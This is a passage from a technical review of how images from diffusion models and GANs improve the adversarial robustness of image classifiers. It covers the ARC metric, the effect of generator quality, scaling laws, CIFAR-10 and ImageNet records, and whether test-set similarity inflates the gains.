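The two sides are equal in some cases. Suppose real examples lie evenly on a sphere of radius 1 and generated ones lie evenly on a sphere of radius 1.2 with the same centre. The best discriminator checks whether an input is more or less than 1.1 from the centre. It is always right while the attacker's budget is below 0.1. At 0.1 or above, the attacker can move examples from both spheres to radius 1.1, so the discriminator can only guess. ARC is therefore 0.1 × ½ = 0.05. The best pairing moves each real example straight outwards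 by 0.2, so the conditional Wasserstein distance is 0.2, which is four times ARC.

The theorem states this equality for any number of classes, but the proof covers only one class, and the equality can fail with two. Suppose a second, equally common class has its real examples at radius 1.2 and its generated ones at radius 1, around the same centre. The real and generated examples now have the same distribution when both classes are combined. ARC is 0 because the discriminator isn't given labels, but the conditional Wasserstein distance is still 0.2.

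ARC can show that a generator is far from the real data but not that it is close, because it gives only a lower bound on the distance. Sehwag and colleagues' guarantee that robustness carries over needs an upper bound, so the case for choosing a generator by its ARC is empirical.

### How good is a ranking of seven?

To estimate ARC, Sehwag and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-18 discriminator at each budget, measured its accuracy under attack on 10,000 generated images and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and combined the results of three runs. The published ARCs are too large for budgets on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, so the budgets are presumably in colour levels. A discriminator that was perfect up to a budget $b$ and useless beyond it would give an ARC of $b/2$. DDPM's ARC of 0.06 therefore corresponds to perfect discrimination up to about an eighth of a colour level, and DiffBigGAN's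 1.55 to about three levels.

ARC ranked all seven generators correctly, which a random ranking would do on average once in 5,040 attempts. DiffCrBigGAN and NDA gave accuracies only 0.3 points apart, so their true order is doubtful, but the match is very unlikely to be luck even if we accept either order.

But we can't tell from this how ARC would perform on other generators. Three of the seven are variants of BigGAN, so they aren't fully independent tests, and DDPM is the only diffusion model. The experiments also used only one dataset and one small classifier. A stronger test would use ARC to predict the ranking of a new set of generators before anyone trained classifiers on their images.

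ARC predicts the order of the classifiers better than the size of the gaps between them. WGAN-ALP's ARC is more than three times StyleGAN's, but their classifiers differ by only 1.5 points. DiffCrBigGAN's ARC is just 0.21 higher than WGAN-ALP's, but its classifier is almost ten points worse. ARC predicted the order less accurately when Sehwag and colleagues trained classifiers without an attacker. StyleGAN has the second-lowest ARC, but its images gave only the fourth-highest clean accuracy.

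Measuring ARC requires adversarially training a series of discriminators, so it may well take more compute than training one small classifier on the generator's images and testing it directly. ARC is probably more useful for understanding why DDPM works. Its discriminators can also score individual images, which is not possible with a classifier's overall accuracy.

### Do better diffusion models still help?

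DDPM images were the standard choice until Wang and colleagues replaced them with images from EDM, a diffusion model published in 2022. They describe the two models' images as visually indistinguishable, but EDM had a lower FID and its images led to more robust classifiers. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* reached 60.73% robust accuracy with a million DDPM images. Wang and colleagues reached 63.96% with a million EDM images, using the same type of network, batch size and number of epochs (800).

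Better images cannot account for all of the 3.23 points, because the EDM images came from a class-conditional model while the DDPM images had pseudo-labels. Wang and colleagues measured a 0.90-point advantage for class-conditional EDM. If that figure holds for the longer schedule, about 2.3 points come from the change from DDPM to EDM and any other differences between the recipes.

Their other experiments show the effect of quality more clearly, because some change only how a model produces its samples. For the first three rows below, they improved the sampling procedure of an existing unconditional diffusion model without retraining the model. For every row, they trained a WRN-28-10 with a million generated images.

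| Source of images | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier model, original sampler | 10.06 | 86.97% | 60.53% |
| Same model, more accurate sampler | 4.03 | 87.82% | 61.29% |
| Same model, sampler and noise schedule from EDM | 2.98 | 88.09% | 61.46% |
| Unconditional EDM | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |
| Class-conditional EDM | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |

The first three rows are good evidence that better images help, since the model's parameters stay the same. However, gains in robust accuracy evidently aren't proportional to reductions in FID. Cutting FID by more than two thirds added only 0.93 points of robust accuracy, while moving to unconditional EDM lowered FID by just 1 more and added 0.99 points.

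Wang and colleagues also varied the number of sampling steps. With unconditional EDM, five steps gave an FID of 37.78 and a robust accuracy of 57.19%. Ten steps gave 2.64 and 61.92%, and twenty gave 1.96 and 62.45%.

The five-step images also show that comparing FIDs across generators can be misleading. Their FID is much worse than BigGAN's 13.78 in Gowal and colleagues' experiments, but training on them gave 1.2 points more robust accuracy. These results come from two studies, but the comparison is fairly reasonable because both used a WRN-28-10 that reached about 54.4% without generated data. However, Wang and colleagues selected the images that a classifier labelled most confidently, which may have removed the worst ones.

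Compared with Gowal and colleagues' DDPM models, EDM lowered FID by 3.5 on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN. With a million generated images and a WRN-28-10, robust accuracy rose by 4.84 points on CIFAR-100, from 30.81% to 35.65%, but by only 0.95 points on SVHN, from 60.90% to 61.85%. This may be partly because pseudo-labels are much less reliable with a hundred classes than with ten digits, so a class-conditional model would help more on CIFAR-100.

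### Is image quality the main reason?

Wang and colleagues concluded that bringing generated data closer to the real data improves robustness, and Bartoldson and colleagues later included image quality in their scaling laws. Huang and colleagues, however, suggest that quality may not be the main reason diffusion images work.

Huang and colleagues base their doubt on an analysis of what classifiers learn. They reduced a network's internal features to a few principal components, the directions along which the features vary most, and counted how many the network needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. A network trained on CIFAR-10 alone needed 14, while one also trained on generated images needed 11. They connect this with other researchers' earlier finding that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones. On this view, generated images may help partly because they show each class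 in a simpler form, which would be a separate advantage from realism.

This is an untested suggestion for future work. A drop from 14 components to 11 is small, and it doesn't show that simpler images cause better robustness. Wang and colleagues' sampler experiment is more direct evidence, and it supports the quality explanation. But quality alone doesn't explain several results either, such as the advantage of class-conditional images with a worse FID, or the large gap between StyleGAN2 and DDPM. One could test the two ideas by sorting a single generator's images by how easily a classifier recognises them, then training on groups that differ in difficulty but are equally close to the real data.

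For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues (2026) still used the EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released three years earlier. For ImageNet, they generated four million images with LightningDiT, a newer diffusion model that works on a compressed code instead of on pixels. Adding these images made their ImageNet classifiers more robust, but they did not compare generators, so we can't tell whether LightningDiT was a better choice than an older model.

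## How much does robust accuracy improve?

On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy without extra photographs rose from 57.14% in 2020 to about 75% in 2025. Generated images explain much of this rise, but the best networks also became larger and were trained for longer. To see what the images contributed, we need comparisons that use the same network.

### The same network with and without generated images

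Gowal and colleagues added a million DDPM images to the training data in each comparison below. For WRN-70-16, the accuracies without generated images are the best earlier results with that network.

| Test | Network | Without | With | Gain (points) | Fall in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 60.73% | 6.29 | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 63.58% | 6.44 | 15% |
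| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | 74.50% | 78.31% | 3.81 | 15% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 56.83% | 60.90% | 4.07 | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 30.03% | 33.49% | 3.46 | 5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 21.56% | 26.66% | 5.10 | 7% |

On CIFAR-10, the generated images removed about the same share of the network's errors under ℓ2 attacks as under ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ2 gain in accuracy is smaller because the network made fewer errors under ℓ2 attacks to begin with. On CIFAR-100, the generated images removed a much smaller share of errors. The Tiny ImageNet result is not a fair test of generated data alone, because its generator was trained on all of ImageNet.

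On CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 trained with a million generated images had higher robust accuracy than WRN-70-16 trained without them, even though WRN-70-16 has over seven times as many parameters. The larger network's robust accuracy was 2.70 points higher than the smaller one's when neither used generated images and 2.85 points higher when both did, so the gains from network size and generated images roughly add up.

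Extra photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images had raised WRN-70-16's robust accuracy by 8.73 points, to 65.87%. A million DDPM images gave about three quarters of that gain, but a smaller share of the gain in clean accuracy. According to RobustBench, the photographs raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%, whereas Gowal and colleagues got 86.94% with the generated images.

The largest gain in a comparison of this kind comes from a different type of network, the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into small patches and uses attention to relate every patch to every other. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained ViT-B/2, a model with 85 million parameters, for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 and 50 million images generated by EDM. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was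 56.85% with CIFAR-10 alone and 73.77% with 90% generated images. Clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%.

This gain of 17 points probably overstates the value of the generated images. A thousand epochs is far too long for adversarial training on 50,000 photographs, and the researchers tested the last version of each network instead of stopping early, so robust overfitting must have lowered the score of the network trained without generated images. Still, a clean accuracy of 77% suggests that this ViT had too little data, as expected, since transformers usually need more data than convolutional networks.

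### Records on CIFAR-10

The table gives the main records for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 by networks that used no extra photographs.

| Year | Source | Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | RobustBench | WRN-70-16 | none | | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
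| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Wu, Song and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 50 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Generated images account for most of the 8.96-point improvement up to 2021. Adding a million of them to training with the same network raised robust accuracy by 6.44 points. The remaining 2.52 points came from using 100 million images and training five times as long.

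Robust accuracy rose by another 4.59 points from 2021 to 2023, although the network and the number of epochs stayed the same and the number of images halved. The main change was replacing pseudo-labeled DDPM images with class-conditional EDM images.

The later gains owe more to computation. Wu, Song and colleagues used the same 50 million images that Wang and colleagues had released, and varied the network and the length of training:

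| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 74.97% |

Training for longer raised robust accuracy by 3.66 points without adding any images, but this much training works only with a large generated set. When 20% of the training data is real, 10,000 epochs use each real image about 2,000 times and each generated image about eight times.

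Wu, Song and colleagues point out that ViT-L/2 has fewer parameters than the WRN-94-16 it outperformed, but a ViT does more computation per parameter than a WRN. ViT-B/2 needs 21.85 billion operations per image, more than half as many as WRN-70-16, with less than a third of the parameters. ViT-L/2 trained about a third as fast as ViT-B/2 on the same hardware, so it probably needs nearly twice as many operations per image as WRN-70-16.

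In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench was still Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71%. Wu, Song and colleagues measured the 74.97% in their own AutoAttack run (one of their tables has 74.94%). A score in this range needs an independent check, because RobustBench lists another network that scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to its unusual design. Huang and colleagues reported 72.03% in 2026 with the smaller ViT-B/2, 50 million images and an extra training signal from the diffusion model's internal features.

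Robust accuracy with WRN-28-10 has barely improved since 2023. Huang and colleagues' best result with it in 2026 was 67.86%, 0.55 points above Wang and colleagues' 2023 result.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 has risen in a similar way. The best WRN-70-16 result without extra photographs rose from 30.03% in 2020 to 42.67% in 2023, well above the 36.88% that the same architecture had reached with extra photographs. The 2023 result still led RobustBench in April 2026. Wu, Song and colleagues report 44.07% for ViT-L/2. For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, they list 84.86% for Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 and 86.06% for their own ViT-L/2, compared with 74.50% before generated data was used.

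These records are unadjusted test scores. Pan and colleagues worry that generated images may resemble the test images too closely, and their concern applies to every record except those from 2020.

### More images or longer training?

Researchers who generate more images usually train for longer as well, so most published results do not isolate the effect of quantity:

| Network | Generator | Generated images | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
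| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRN-28-10 | DDPM | 1 million | 400 | 60.73% |
| WRN-28-10 | DDPM | 100 million | 2,000 | 63.38% |
| WRN-28-10 | EDM | 1 million | 400 | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | EDM | 1 million | 800 | 63.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | EDM | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | DDPM | 1 million | 400 | 63.58% |
| WRN-70-16 | DDPM | 100 million | 2,000 | 66.10% |
| WRN-70-16 | EDM | 50 million | 2,000 | 70.69% |

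More images don't help much if training is short. After 400 epochs, Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached 63.69% with 20 million images, only 0.34 points more than with one million. Training for 400 epochs processes only 20 million images in total, including the real ones, so most of the larger set would appear once or not at all.

Doubling the number of epochs with the same million images also helped little, adding 0.61 points. But training on 20 million images for 2,400 epochs added 3.96 points, probably because the larger set delays memorisation.

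Better generated images can replace a much larger number of worse ones. A million EDM images gave WRN-28-10 almost exactly the same robust accuracy as 100 million DDPM images, with a fifth of the training. Better labels and other changes to the training recipe explain some of this, but the result suggests that a mediocre generator should be improved before it is used to generate many more images.

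### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict robustness from the number of parameters $N$, the number of training images $D$, and the generator's FID $F$. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. With rare exceptions, each network saw each image only once, so $D$ measures both the amount of data and the length of training.

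They varied image quality by using three kinds of generator and, for EDM, by changing the number of sampling steps:

| Generator | Sampling steps | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 |
| Discriminator Guidance | 20 | 1.65 |

PFGM++ is related to diffusion models. Discriminator Guidance steers a diffusion model's sampling with a second network trained to recognise generated images.

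For each trained network, Bartoldson and colleagues measured the TRADES loss on the CIFAR-10 test set under a 40-step PGD attack. Their main formula for this loss adds a quality term to a formula that earlier researchers had used for language models. With the exponents renamed, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{r}}{D^{q}} + E\,(1+F)^{s}$$

$A$, $B$, $E$ and the exponents are constants fitted to the results. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The second is the loss due to having too few images. The third is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. A higher FID raises the second and third terms.

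The size of the quality effect follows from the reported floors of 0.48 at an FID of 0 and 0.56 at PFGM++'s FID of 1.76, which imply that $s$ is about 0.15. At an FID of 6.79, the floor would then be about 0.65. Therefore, no number of images from a bad generator can make up for their poor quality.

They fitted most of the constants to 40 training runs with Discriminator Guidance images, and the two quality exponents to runs with three sets of EDM images. The formula then predicted the losses for the six-step EDM images and the PFGM++ images, which they had not used in fitting. It did not fit well when they included the five-step images. To cover those too, they replaced the middle term with

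$$\left(\frac{B}{D} + (QF)^{k/q}\right)^{q}$$

where $Q$ and $k$ are further constants. While $B/D$ is the larger part of the sum, adding images reduces the loss. Once $B/D$ is much smaller than the part that depends on FID, adding images makes almost no difference. This happens sooner with poor images.

### How to divide the computation

The formula also gives the best way to split a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that training takes about $C = 7822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, compared with $6ND$ for a language model. The ten attack steps account for part of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from convolutions, which apply the same parameters at many places in an image.

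If we minimise the loss for a given $C$, the best network size and number of images are

$$N^* \propto C^{\,q/(p+q)}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{\,p/(p+q)}$$

The fitted exponents are 0.48 for network size and 0.52 for the number of images, so with ten times as much computation, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and trained on about 3.3 times as many images.

The best balance between network size and number of images changes if the images are poor. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated the exponents separately for each generator, using the lowest loss that any network reached with each amount of computation. For five-step EDM images, the exponents were 0.73 for network size and 0.27 for the number of images, so ten times as much computation would call for a network 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as many images.

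By these estimates, the network with which Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% was too large and was trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the same amount of computation to train WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. By their formula, that is enough computation for the smaller network to process about 340 million images instead of 100 million. WRN-82-8 reached 71.59% robust accuracy, 0.9 percentage points more than the larger network, and it takes less than a third of the computation to run.

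This is good evidence for the practical advice, because they chose the network before they knew the result. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the better division of computation, because they also used better images than Wang and colleagues did.

For their best result, they trained WRN-94-16 on 500 million images, counting repeats, using over $10^{21}$ operations. One in eight of those images was a real photograph. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy. Real photographs are evidently not essential for training the classifier once the generator is good enough, although the generator itself learned from them.

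### The predicted ceiling

If we set $F$ to zero and let $N$ and $D$ grow without limit, only the constant $E$ remains. Bartoldson and colleagues converted $E$ into a robust accuracy of about 90%. They estimated that, even with perfect images, reaching this level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

These numbers are very uncertain. The estimate involves about four billion times as much computation as the largest run they used to fit the formula, and images better than any they had. The ceiling also depends on their choice of formula. A simple power law with no floor, which they fitted to the lowest losses for PFGM++ images, predicted a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, but the main formula can never go below 0.56 for those images. The experiments were far too small to tell which prediction is right.

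All of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks were WideResNets, and they say that others should test their results on transformers and on ImageNet. Wu, Song and colleagues' result is consistent with the ceiling, since 75% is still far below 90%, but it shows that a different architecture can give further gains with EDM images of slightly lower quality. The estimate of 3,000 years is best read as an argument against relying on larger WideResNets alone.

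### When people misclassify the attacked images

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer match their labels. Earlier researchers had thought the budgets RobustBench uses were too small for this to happen. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence in each answer as high or low. The three people then classified the originals.

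On average, people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images they were shown, and GPT-4 about 44%. The researchers assumed that people would also be right about the 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly under attack. This gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole test set, very close to the predicted ceiling.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, an attack could turn a horse into what looked like a different animal. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

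Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore account for 28% of the network's errors under attack. In the other 72%, at least some of the labellers could still recognise the right class, so the network has plenty of room to improve before invalid images become the main obstacle.

The match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks. The people were 25% less accurate on attacked images than on the originals, so they must have misclassified between 11% and 15% of the originals too, depending on whether the 25% is in percentage points or relative. CIFAR-10 images are tiny and some are hard to recognise anyway, so about a third or more of their errors on attacked images may have nothing to do with the attack.

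The human figure also depends on which network AutoAttack was trying to fool. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to attack robust networks fooled people more often than images made to attack ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images could rise as networks become more robust. The estimate also comes from only three people, all from the research team, so it could easily be off by a few points.

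Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that 100% is a sensible target at a budget of 8/255. It also raises a problem for training, because if an attack turns a horse into another animal, the network still learns to call it a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary signs that this happens.

### ImageNet

Generated images were slow to help on ImageNet. In 2021, Sehwag and colleagues gained only 0.3 points from 400,000 DDPM images at 64 × 64 pixels. Huang and colleagues had much more success in 2026 with four million LightningDiT images, full-sized inputs and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

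| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ℓ∞) | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-B | none | 71.91% | 49.40% | 40.01% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% | 54.34% | 43.54% |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 73.75% | 51.62% | 53.26% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% | 54.88% | 50.75% |

Huang and colleagues improved the ℓ∞ robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, by 4.94 points and that of ViT-B/16 by 3.26. Repeated runs varied by less than half a point, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. They are not far below the 6.29 points that Gowal and colleagues gained on CIFAR-10, even though Huang and colleagues generated only about three images for every real one and Gowal and colleagues generated twenty.

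Both networks started from DINOv3, a large vision model that had already learned general features from unlabeled photographs. The results therefore show that generated images can help even a network with this head start. They don't measure how much the images would help a network trained from scratch. Part of the gain may also come from longer training.

The last column shows how networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks did when Huang and colleagues tested them with an ℓ2 attack of size 2. The generated images made ConvNeXt-B more robust to this attack but ViT-B/16 about 2.5 points less robust. On CIFAR-10, the equivalent score was 66.70% for a WRN-28-10 trained with a million generated images, compared with 62.28% for a slightly larger network trained without them. The loss on ImageNet may therefore be specific to that ViT, but it shows that a gain against one kind of attack doesn't guarantee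 a gain against another.

The highest robust accuracy on ImageNet from training with generated data is still 71.54%, reported by Wu, Huang and colleagues, who also scaled up the network. Robust accuracy on ImageNet also depends heavily on the perturbation budget and on what a network learned before adversarial training, so the difference between this figure and Huang and colleagues' 54.88% doesn't measure the gain from more images. Wang (2024) reported a similar score with real images in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reaching 71.0% with a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images from the web.

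## Are the measured gains real?

Pan and colleagues argue that generated images raise scores on RobustBench partly because large generated sets contain near-duplicates of the test images. They compare images by their features instead of pixel by pixel. By this measure, generated sets resemble the test set significantly more than the original training set does, and the test images with the closest generated matches gain the most robustness. Training on as little as 1% of the generated images, chosen for their similarity to the test set, could give robustness comparable to training on all of them.

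They call this an "implicit information advantage" and conclude that current benchmarks may overestimate how well robustness generalises. If they are right, networks trained on generated images should lose more robustness on new photographs than other networks do.

### Close matches without access to the test set

A generator that never saw the test images can still land near them, because it has learned the distribution they come from. Its samples will then be just as close to any other new photographs from that distribution. Let $A(h)$ be the robust accuracy of a classifier $h$ on the whole distribution, and $\hat A(h)$ its robust accuracy on the test set. If the test images are independent draws that had no influence on $h$, then

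$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A(h)\mid h\big]=A(h)$$

The test score is therefore right on average, even if some of the training images happen to look very much like test images.

Large sets also come closer to the test images simply because they are large. If images vary in $k$ independent ways, the distance from a test image to the nearest of $n$ samples shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/k}$. With $k=20$, the nearest of 50 million samples is about 30% closer than the nearest of 50,000, even if both sets follow the same distribution. Fifty million new photographs would come just as close. A fairer comparison uses sets of equal size. Gowal and colleagues did this in their nearest-neighbour test and found that DDPM's images were no closer to the test set than to the training set.

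Test images with close matches gain the most, which is also unsurprising because classifiers generally do better on inputs that resemble their training examples. Extra photographs would therefore probably produce the same pattern.

The formula fails if the test set influences training in some other way. For example, researchers often choose a mixing factor or a network by its test accuracy, which makes the best published scores slightly too high. But they do this both with and without generated data, so it probably explains little of the difference in accuracy.

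### Selecting images by their similarity to the test set

Choosing the 1% of images closest to the test set is different because it lets the test images influence the classifier. Even without their labels, the test images carry information about the test distribution.

The Gaussian problem, in which resampling was useless, shows how this works. Samples from a Gaussian fitted to ten examples of a class centre on the estimated mean $w$, which differs from the true mean $\mu$. The test inputs of that class centre on $\mu$, so the samples closest to them have an average slightly nearer to $\mu$. Training on only those samples gives a better classifier, but the improvement comes from the test inputs.

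The 1% result therefore shows that a small set chosen using the test images can work very well. It doesn't show that the full set works for the same reason, since nobody used the test images to choose it. A random 1% might also do fairly well. For a set of 50 million images, 1% is 500,000, or 50 for every test image in CIFAR-10, and Wang and colleagues found that 500,000 generated images were enough to prevent the late fall in robust accuracy.

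Splitting the 10,000 test images in half could separate these explanations. A researcher would select the 1% of images closest to one half, train on them, and measure robust accuracy on both halves. Equal accuracy would mean that the selected images are useful in general, while higher accuracy on the half used for selection would show the effect of using the test set to choose images. With 5,000 images in each half, a difference of about two points would be detectable, and repeating the test with the halves swapped would make it more sensitive.

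### New test images

To find out whether the full generated sets inflate scores, we need test images from a new collection. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* uses a similar method for language models. It compares accuracy on a benchmark with accuracy on a held-out set that requires the same abilities, and measures how much the gap widens when training data is added. Synthetic data close to the benchmark could inflate scores as much as training on the test set itself. So the kind of inflation that Pan and colleagues describe can happen, although an image generator fitted to CIFAR-10's training set is not targeted at the test images in the same way.

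The closest existing test for image classifiers comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*. They attacked hundreds of robust networks on images that differ from the standard test set. Four of their CIFAR-10 variants consist of other pictures:

- CIFAR-10.1 has 2,000 new images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 came.
- CIFAR-10.2 is a second new sample from that collection, with 2,000 test images.
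- CINIC contains ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, reduced to CIFAR-10's size.
- CIFAR-10-R contains artistic renditions of eight of the classes.

They also applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five severity levels. The score for shifted images gives equal weight to the corruptions and the four variants. Because AutoAttack would have taken too long, they used a faster attack whose results were generally within half a point of AutoAttack's.

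| Extra training images | Network | Standard test images | Shifted images | Unseen attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | WRN-34-20 | 53.5% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| photographs | WRN-70-16 | 66.0% | 42.5% | 34.0% |
| 100 million from DDPM | WRN-70-16 | 66.2% | 42.7% | 33.6% |
| 50 million from EDM | WRN-70-16 | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |

The network trained with photographs and the one trained with DDPM images are almost equally robust on standard images, and both lose 23.5 points on shifted ones. If near-duplicates of test images explained much of the DDPM network's score, it should have lost more than the other network. The comparison may even favour the photographs, which came from the same collection as CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2.

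The EDM result is less reassuring, because moving from DDPM to EDM images raised robust accuracy by 4.5 points on standard images but only 1.7 on shifted ones. This could mean the 4.5-point gain is inflated, but networks also vary in how well they handle shifted images for other reasons. Two WRN-28-10 networks in the benchmark score 59.8% and 60.1% on standard images but differ by 1.5 points on shifted ones.

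Li and colleagues also fitted a straight line that predicts robustness on shifted images from robustness on standard ones. A network's effective robustness is its actual score on shifted images minus the score the line predicts. If scores on the standard test set were inflated, effective robustness would fall, because the predicted score would rise without any improvement on shifted images. In their experiments, extra data raised effective robustness instead, and generated images did about as well as photographs on dataset shifts. But they describe the benefit as limited. By extrapolating the line, they estimate that even a network with perfect robustness on CIFAR-10 would reach only 66% on shifted images.

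This is good evidence that most of the gain is real, but it doesn't show how large any inflation might be. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, the datasets closest to new draws from the original distribution, together determine only a quarter of the shifted score. A decisive experiment would train the same network with no extra images, with generated images and with photographs, then attack all three versions on a large, newly collected test set. CIFAR-10.1 alone is rather small for this, since robust accuracy measured on its 2,000 images has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

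### Attacks that training did not include

Generated images might also help networks resist AutoAttack without helping much against better attacks. For CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists both the robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy under any known attack. A newer attack called MALT lowered the score of Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000, and the score of their WRN-28-10 by six images.

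These small changes are more meaningful when compared with the results for a defence whose score did depend on the choice of attack. MeanSparse adds an operation to the larger of these networks after training, and the modified network scored 44.78% under AutoAttack. An attack that replaced the gradient of the added operation with an approximation lowered this to 42.25%, below the original network's score.

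Changing the threat model has a much larger effect. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues report that a WRN-34-10 trained without generated images has 55.27% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 62.28% under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5. A WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images scored 67.31% and 70.25%, respectively. The ℓ2 gain is therefore about two thirds of the ℓ∞ gain, even though neither network was trained against ℓ2 attacks.

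Further progress on ℓ∞ attacks has not always improved robustness to ℓ2 attacks. With 50 million generated images, WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks but 69.78% against ℓ2 attacks, slightly below the smaller network's ℓ2 result. The same architecture reaches about 85% against ℓ2 attacks when trained directly against them. On ImageNet, generated images reduced one vision transformer's robustness to ℓ2 attacks.

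Li and colleagues' score for unseen attacks covers a wider range. It averages results against an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 12/255, an ℓ2 attack, two limited by a measure of perceived similarity, one that changes colours, and one that shifts parts of the image. The DDPM network gained 5.8 points over the network trained without extra data, less than half of its 12.7-point gain on the standard test. Photographs gave a similar gain of 6.2 points.

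Across the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ordinary robust accuracy explained 98% of the variation in robustness to the larger ℓ∞ budget, but only 2% of the variation in robustness to one of the perceptual attacks. The training method can matter more than the data for robustness to unseen attacks. A WRN-34-20 trained with hypersphere embedding scored 46.2% on unseen attacks, over ten points more than the EDM network, although its ordinary robust accuracy was only 53.8%.

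### Information from other datasets

Even a real gain may not come from the training set alone. RobustBench lists Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks as using no extra data, although they were trained with 50 million generated images. This is reasonable if the generator learned only from CIFAR-100's training set. But a generator, a labelling classifier or a starting network that learned from other photographs can bring in information that the training set lacks, so the limit set by the data processing inequality no longer applies.

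For Tiny ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues used a generator trained on ImageNet photographs, which outnumber those in Tiny ImageNet by more than ten to one. Adding the generated images raised clean accuracy from 51.56% to 60.95%. On CIFAR-100, where the generator was trained only on the training set, their WRN-70-16 had slightly lower clean accuracy than the best earlier network of that size, 60.46% compared with 60.86%. The datasets differ in other ways, but the large rise on Tiny ImageNet suggests that the ImageNet photographs contributed a good deal.

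In the ImageNet experiments of Huang and colleagues, the classifier brings in outside information because it starts from DINOv3. This raises the final accuracy, but it cannot alone explain the gain from generated images, because the classifiers trained without those images also started from DINOv3.

A generator trained only on ImageNet can also receive information about other photographs through an image encoder. Huang and colleagues note that some recent diffusion models train faster because their designers align the models' internal features with those of large self-supervised encoders. If such an encoder was trained on photographs outside ImageNet, some of what it learned may reach the generated images.

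A single score, such as the 71.54% that Wu, Huang and colleagues report on ImageNet, can combine all of these contributions. Isolating the value of the generated images requires a second run with the same starting network and no generated images. Attributing that value to ImageNet alone also requires a generator trained only on ImageNet.

### Copies of training images

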